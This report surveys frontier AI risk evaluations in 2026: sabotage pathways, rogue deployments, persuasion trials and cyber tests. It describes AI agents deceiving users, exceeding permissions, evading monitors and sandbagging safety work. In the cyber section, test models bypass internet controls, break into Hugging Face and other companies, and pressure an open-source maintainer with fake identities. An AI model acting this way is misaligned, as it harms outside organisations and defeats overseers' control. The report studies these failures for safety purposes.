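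Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgements are compatible because faster research isn't itself a catastrophe. Someone would still have to misuse the resulting lead, or an AI system would have to act on a dangerous goal, and measuring research speed gives no evidence about either.

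### Undermining an organisation from inside

The third danger is sabotage. Developers and governments already let AI write important code and analyse important results. A model with that access could quietly make a later catastrophe more likely without escaping or transforming research, for example by distorting the research meant to keep its successors safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the company focused on sabotage because it becomes a distinct danger as models improve and would be hard to respond to without preparation. They contrast sabotage with hallucination, where a model makes things up.

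In its February 2026 report, Anthropic describes eight pathways and expects nearly all the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come through one of them or something similar. For each pathway, it estimates how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It then rates how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and from monitoring.

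| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from lack of propensity | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, across many tasks | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Corrupting a few important pieces of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
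| Tampering with later models' training data | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Escaping and operating independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

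The pathways require different evidence. If a pathway requires a model to misbehave often, evaluators can look for bad behaviour across many ordinary situations, since a model with consistently harmful goals would probably show them somewhere. If it requires the model to do something rare and difficult, ordinary behaviour is less informative, and evaluators need to know whether the model could carry out a complex plan without making an obvious mistake.

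Capability tests are least useful for assessing whether a model will deliberately do safety research slightly worse than it can. Any model that can do the research well can also do it badly, so a low score couldn't rule this out. Anthropic relies mainly on its finding that Opus 4.6 doesn't seem inclined to underperform deliberately. It also argued in February that people still took part in every critical piece of research, and that selective underperformance was unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long. The company expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of its safety work.

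Capability tests bear indirectly on all eight pathways. Anthropic trusts its observations of the model's behaviour partly because it thinks the model is too unreliable, and too poor at concealment, to fake good behaviour consistently. If tests showed that the model could reliably deceive its evaluators, that would not prove bad intentions, but Anthropic could no longer treat good behaviour in its tests as strong evidence of good intentions. Anthropic also says that a few unmistakable attempts at sabotage in real use could lead it to withdraw the model from important work.

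In August 2026 Anthropic kept the eight pathways but raised its risk rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed this part of the report too, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report.

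The August version also seems to have a narrower threat model. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August version excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He objects that an AI can do great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else, and gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which had corrupted part of the company's training process that summer, apparently without intending to. The narrower definition makes the argument easier to follow, since mistakes and plots call for different safeguards. But flawed safety research harms an organisation about as much whether or not the AI intended the flaws.

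### METR's search for rogue deployments

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models.

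The investigators considered what the agents could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would stop them. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

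METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what users had allowed, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This evidence about motive doesn't fit the classic story of AI seeking power very well. Bostrom's argument about power-seeking still applies in principle, but an evaluator who looked only for a model plotting to take over would have missed most of the misbehaviour METR found.

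METR's choice of threat model made the question much easier to answer. A rogue deployment either exists or doesn't, it needs computers to run on, and investigators can ask how large it is, how long it would last and whether anyone would find it. METR could therefore put an upper bound on the risk across four companies with different models and safeguards, and it can repeat the exercise to see whether the result has changed. It could also test real defences by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's working notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This suggests that current models, whose reasoning the company can read, would find it very hard to evade such monitors.

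However, these conclusions don't cover indirect ways of undermining human control. Only two of Anthropic's eight pathways, escape and unauthorised copies inside the company, are rogue deployments in themselves. An agent that does safety research badly or gives slanted advice to an official is running with permission on an assigned task, so investigators could search every computer for unauthorised deployments and find none.

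The gap also affects the conclusion about rogue deployments. METR assumes that a company investigating one would have sound tools and a reasonably accurate picture of its own models. If AI systems had helped build those tools and done it badly, deliberately or not, an investigation might fail where METR expects it to succeed. In early 2026 this was probably a small worry, because people still reviewed most of the important work and METR found agents weak at stealth and strategic judgement. The worry grows as companies hand more of their safety research to the models they are trying to check.

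## Persuasion: why some suites test it and others dropped it

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangerous capabilities, partly because they imagine different victims. A disloyal AI would need to be persuasive to corrupt a government's decisions from inside, as would a chatbot to change voters' minds or slowly take over a lonely person's judgement.

### The framework decisions

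The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and gave two reasons. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and it supported state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which include the high threshold for severe harm described earlier. It said it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion was still not tracked in November 2026.

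Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical explanation, which was that persuasion failed OpenAI's requirement that a harm be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. He replied that persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo once it had started. OpenAI's own explanation points more to the size of the harm, but the company did not argue that persuasion could never contribute to thousands of deaths.

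Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The threshold remains in the April 2026 update of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), but the company calls it exploratory. Google DeepMind expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, which it treats as a reason not to demand very expensive security for such a model. Under OpenAI's criteria, the same belief would be a reason not to track the danger at all.

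The EU Code of Practice also names harmful manipulation, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Speed and irreversibility can strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but neither is essential. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the chapter must always assess manipulation. They therefore can't leave it out on the grounds that the damage would be slow.

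### Four threat models

"Persuasion" covers at least four threat models, and each needs its own test.

| Threat model | Target | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a mind in one conversation | An ordinary person, on one question | A randomised trial that compares people's opinions and actions with those of a control group |
| Moving public opinion at scale | Millions of people, many of them uninterested | A field trial that records how many people take part, how long the effect lasts and what each changed mind costs |
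| Manipulation over a long relationship | Someone who trusts or depends on the model | Repeated measurements over months, covering isolation, spending and major decisions |
| A model manipulating its own overseers | A few trained and suspicious people | A trial in which reviewers approve or reject the work of a model that is secretly trying to mislead them |

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A companion chatbot might lose every debate and still persuade a devoted user to stop seeing friends. This would be hard to test directly, because evaluators can't ethically assign people to a harmful relationship. But they could randomly assign volunteers either an ordinary companion or one designed to encourage independence, and follow both groups for several months.

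In oversight, a few wrong approvals can matter more than the average change in reviewers' opinions. Suppose a model submits 100 pieces of flawed code. Reviewers approve two when the model describes its work plainly, and six when it argues as persuasively as it can. Those four additional approvals might be enough to disable a safeguard. But reviewers also rejected the other 94 pieces, and some of those rejections could expose the model. An evaluator would need to count how often reviewers became suspicious as well as how often they approved flawed code.

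### Experiments with one conversation

Most of the evidence comes from trials of a single conversation. In a trial by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were about 81% higher than with a human opponent. For example, if 30% of people would have moved toward a human opponent's view, about 44% would have moved toward GPT-4's. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. The researchers measured opinions straight after the debate, so the trial does not show how long the change lasted.

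*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports much larger experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, and rated their agreement with a position before and after on a 100-point scale. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. When they recontacted some participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

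These results weaken a popular version of the threat, in which an AI studies each voter and finds the perfect personal appeal. Giving the models information about the participant increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. This seems to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' result, though the two trials used different baselines and topics. For political opinions, I expect the 0.43-point estimate to be the better guide, because that trial tested three methods of personalisation on many more people.

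The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the gain in persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

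Extra training also increased persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a system to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available Llama model. The model's effect rose from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer who tests only the standard version of its own model could therefore underestimate what a determined propagandist can achieve. But the result also suggests that safeguards on the largest models would do little to stop that propagandist, who could use a small model instead.

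Phuong and colleagues' 2024 tests at Google DeepMind also used single conversations, but with more varied goals. The model tried to make a stranger like it, to get someone to donate part of a bonus payment to charity, and to convince people of false answers to factual questions. In other tests, it appeared to help with one task while trying to get the person to click a link or run code. These hidden-agenda tests are closer to fraud, or to misleading an overseer, than to political persuasion, because the model tries to get the person to take a particular action while concealing the reason.

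### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Google DeepMind now tests its threshold with human participants. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that it was far below the warning level.

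*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read one-sided cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

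The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its policy replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will change people's minds.

The measure of success has the opposite problem. Google DeepMind distinguishes manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which supplies evidence. But Akbulut and colleagues count every change of belief or behaviour, so a participant convinced by a good argument counts the same as one who gave in to a threat. And if Hackenburg and colleagues are right that presenting many factual claims, some of them inaccurate, works best, the most effective harmful persuasion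 may contain few of the tactics on the manipulation checklist.

Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The weak health results may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison. A company that tested only British participants on public policy would therefore have little basis for predicting its model's effect on investment decisions in India.

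Akbulut and colleagues report no follow-up, and they did not study companionship, romance or effects on whole groups. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. Google DeepMind plans to examine audio, video and AI agents next, and is considering how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

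### Tests that miss their threat model

The mismatch between threat and test is much larger in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI worries about large-scale disinformation and damage to society's ability to work out what is true, but it tests for this with a version of Make-me-say, the codeword game described earlier, with another AI model as the victim. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it did badly on a simple test.

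That conclusion does not follow, because winning the game is not an easier version of running a disinformation campaign. A campaign needs plausible articles, a way to distribute them and people who will read them. None of this requires tricking anyone into saying a codeword, so a model that is very bad at the game could still be excellent at writing false news.

Other tests measure propensity and safeguards by checking whether a model will try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google DeepMind's outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly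 harmful responses. The two groups used different prompts and standards for a harmful answer. Neither result shows whether the responses would have convinced a real person.

Tests relevant to overseeing a model mostly measure whether it can hide what it is doing. In one of Google DeepMind's stealth challenges, the model plays a customer-support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, and it has to avoid occasional automated checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational-awareness challenges. These abilities would help a model deceive its developer, but the support-agent challenge doesn't require it to persuade a suspicious person. A model that is bad at avoiding checks might still be good at explaining away what they found.

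### Is persuasion a catastrophic capability?

The case for leaving persuasion off the list is roughly that even a very persuasive model would not cause a catastrophe. On this view, AI changes people's minds only a little, it struggles to reach the people it would need to convince, and any harm builds up slowly enough for society to respond.

The claim that effects are small has decent support for ordinary political opinions. If a conversation moves someone ten points on a 100-point scale and 40% of that remains after a month, the lasting change is four points. Rival campaigns that both use AI could also cancel out some of each other's effect. But four points could decide a close referendum, and models trained to persuade would probably shift opinions more. The larger weakness is that these figures are averages for paid volunteers discussing public policy, so they provide little evidence about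 how a chatbot could influence someone who has confided in it every night for a year.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the difficulty of reaching an audience. Their participants had signed up for a study, and it isn't clear how many people would choose to have a long political argument with an AI. If a conversation has a lasting effect of four points, average opinion moves by 0.04 points when 1% of a population has one and by two points when half the population does. A campaign would gain as much from doubling its audience as from doubling the model's persuasiveness, but the trials measure only persuasiveness.

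There is some evidence on the other side, since participants stayed for seven turns on average when they needed only two to get paid. More importantly, a popular assistant already has an audience, and whoever controls its hidden instructions can slant its answers without recruiting anybody. The difficulty of reaching people is a good reason to worry less about an outside propagandist, but not about a company or government that controls a widely used assistant. Google DeepMind defines misuse as threat actors exploiting a deployed or stolen model, which doesn't obviously include the organisation that runs it.

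The remaining premise is that gradual harm gives people time to respond. They might notice a campaign, publicise it and change the law. Most of the persuasive effect also fades within a month, which suggests that a propagandist would have to keep going. But slow harm can still be irreversible, as Mowshowitz argued, particularly if it weakens the press or the courts that would otherwise correct it. A short-lived change of mind can also have permanent results if the person votes, signs a contract or orders an attack before it fades. Under OpenAI's own rule, a slow harm still qualifies if nobody could feasibly remedy it.

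Together, the premises make a fairly good case that an outsider with a persuasive chatbot is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by changing public opinion. They give much less reason to dismiss manipulation over a long relationship, a question no published trial has settled, and they barely apply to a model manipulating its overseers. A model trying to get its developer to switch off a monitor might have to convince only one manager, once, and that manager already works with it. OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards includes deception, but the company can't learn from trials with thousands of strangers how often that manager would agree.

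## Cyberattack: skills tested in isolation, and harm done during the tests

Cyber evaluators can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it, so their tests are more realistic than most tests in biology or persuasion. The threat model behind most of these tests is a human attacker who uses a released model to break into computers. In 2026, however, models broke into real computers during the tests, with no human attacker directing them.

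### What cyber evaluations measure

The simplest tests are isolated challenges in which a model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. They cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). Harder benchmarks measure whether a model can find new flaws in software or turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic uses CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI uses ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution.

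One of AISI's two cyber ranges (the practice networks described earlier) is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A good result therefore shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it can get past a security team.

The set-up of these tests reflects the human attacker in the threat model. AISI gave models access to the open internet because a capable attacker would have it, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure the most a model can do. Developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs before its release, on the assumption that the danger begins when the public gets access.

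### How fast the scores are rising

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives a time horizon for isolated challenges, similar to METR's but using an 80% success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which means that the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year rather than 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

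AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, so the tests can hardly measure further improvement. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

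In May, models still had some room to improve on the ranges. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

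OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold. When it released the model, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the contractor Irregular, concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. Despite a big rise in overall ability, Astra scored 52% for evading detection, a skill that real attackers need, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

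### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harmful operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks many commentators focus on AI developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but considers the risk "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the whole sequence from choosing a target to stealing its data.

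One of the attackers was an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents researched the targets, helped run the phishing campaigns and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows.

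Anthropic also disrupted suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One collected 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for login credentials left in the code. Another stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Isolated challenges could have shown that a model had some of the skills these people used, but not how much it would speed up the whole operation. Benchmarks for finding new flaws would have been even less informative about the app search, since finding credentials left in public code doesn't require a new flaw. AISI's ranges are closer to the real operation because they test linked steps. But they start after the break-in, so they would not have tested the phishing, and they have no active defenders, so they would not have tested the rebuilding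 of detected malware. AISI is now adding active defences.

None of these tests measures how many victims an attacker can reach. Suppose a criminal can attack 20 targets a week and succeeds against 5% of them, breaching one. If AI lets the criminal attack 400 a week at the same success rate, the criminal breaches 20. A benchmark that records only the success rate would show no change. To detect the difference, evaluators could give moderately skilled people a large set of practice companies and a fixed amount of time, then count how many they breach with and without the model.

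The misuse report is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no control group, so its estimates of uplift are investigators' judgements about speed, scale and depth. It also found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attackers did all this with weaker ones. That is worrying, but it also means the comparison between exploits and whole operations may not hold for models as good as Astra at finding flaws.

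### Attacks on real systems during the tests

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly an internal research model that it never intended to release. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. From about 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

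Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to use an AI company's model in their defence, but its guardrails against hacking got in their way, so they turned to an open Chinese model. The guardrails were designed to stop human attackers, and they slowed down the response to an attack by AI.

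Afterwards OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It now isolates risky work more strictly, and automated systems must monitor the reasoning of its stronger models whenever those models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

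OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations. The first incident was in April. The tests took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

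In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

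Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Even without counting the January case, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

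According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Evaluators who test these models with reduced safeguards must now keep them off the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and confirm that each task can be solved. They must also state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be wrong.

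On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Over the previous three days, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

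AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and disclosed the incident on 4 August. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

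### Poor security or the wrong threat model?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). There is a good case for this. Its models could reach the internet without breaking out, and they had been told in their prompts that everything they could reach was simulated. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The monitors that covered much of OpenAI's other work were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

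Poor security explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic's first account relied heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic has since said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the attacks, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model that stopped in July may have done so by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

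In a separate AISI investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result. The model often attacked in simulated situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies. Anthropic now names a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: biased reasoning about whether the environment is real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

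The threat model helps to explain why the security was weak. If danger comes from attackers after release, removing safeguards for a test before release seems safe. OpenAI ran its evaluations partly to find out which safeguards the released model would need, so it ran them without those safeguards. Anthropic had strengthened its defences since April, but admits that "what this work missed was evaluations". AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. All three organisations had expert staff and left a similar gap, which suggests a shared assumption more than three unrelated mistakes, although they may also have copied common practice without much thought. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) now describes risks as emerging earlier, during AI development.

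The human-misuse threat model was partly right, since human attackers do use these models, as Anthropic's misuse report shows, but it left out the models' own behaviour. Developers had already considered AI acting on its own, including escapes and rogue deployments, but they assigned that danger to other tests and usually imagined an AI with dangerous long-term goals. The models in these incidents were mostly trying to finish a hacking exercise, so a threat model based on a scheming AI would have led evaluators to look for the wrong motive.

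Evaluators had also treated capability and propensity as separate questions, but the incidents suggest that a demanding capability test can make misbehaviour more likely. In such tests, evaluators remove safeguards, set very hard tasks and allow a lot of computing time. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Most of the activity came from agents that used very large amounts of reasoning. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by more than a hundredfold.

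Anthropic's separate propensity tests gave no warning. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

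The result also depends on the scenario. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct if the tests present different temptations, so companies and governments can't rely on a single figure for how well a model respects limits.

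The incidents also don't show how often models misbehave in general. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But AISI repeated one difficult challenge with open internet access and counted attempts, while Anthropic searched many kinds of evaluation and counted actual break-ins.

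The incidents also provide evidence about capability. Hugging Face was a working company with real defences, so the breach is evidence of capability against a defended target, which AISI's undefended ranges could not show. Anthropic's cases are less informative here because the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. Evaluators who score each run as one agent's work would then overestimate what an agent can do alone, and could still underestimate what a group can do. Ordinary cheating distorts scores too, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

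Evaluators now have to weigh the realism of an online test against the safety of outsiders. AISI is building finer controls that let some traffic through, and Anthropic allows internet access for unreleased models only if evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Detection is uncertain, however. Some of Anthropic's new monitors read a model's reasoning, and when Anthropic tried them on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

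## Harms the main suites do not test

In the cyber incidents, evaluators knew about the danger but looked for it in other tests. The main test suites leave out some other dangers altogether. These are uncovered risk, meaning risk from pathways that the threat model does not list. Developers can see some of these harms already happening but consider them too small to count as catastrophes. Others would come from many AI systems and institutions affecting one another, so a test of a single model couldn't reveal them. Still others would come from people the developer didn't think of as attackers, such as its own contractors or managers.

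### Harms that are already happening

Anthropic publishes both a list of the catastrophes it prepares for and a record of how people misuse its models, so readers can compare the two. Its February 2026 risk report covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI, and automated research. Its September 2026 misuse report describes seven areas of harm.

| Area of misuse | One case | Threat model in the risk reports |
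|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets | None for human attackers |
| Influence operations | About 1,000 fake accounts used to target Malaysian voters | None |
| Surveillance | Interception of phone traffic across Mali | None |
| Scams and fraud | AI personas on more than 20 dating apps | None |
| Biological misuse | Virus research intended for a military institute | Known and novel weapons |
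| Conventional weapons | Guided rockets in Yemen | None |
| Illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs) | More than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba | None, though the August 2026 report discusses it |

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can identify people by voice when they change cards. At the consultant's request, the component that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer required a warrant.

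Claude's contribution was ordinary software engineering. Most evaluators would record that skill as a coding score, and the developer would probably advertise it. Evaluators would treat it as a dangerous capability only if their threat model included a government that wants to watch its whole population but lacks engineers. They could then estimate how many engineers it would take to build the same system without AI, and how long they would need.

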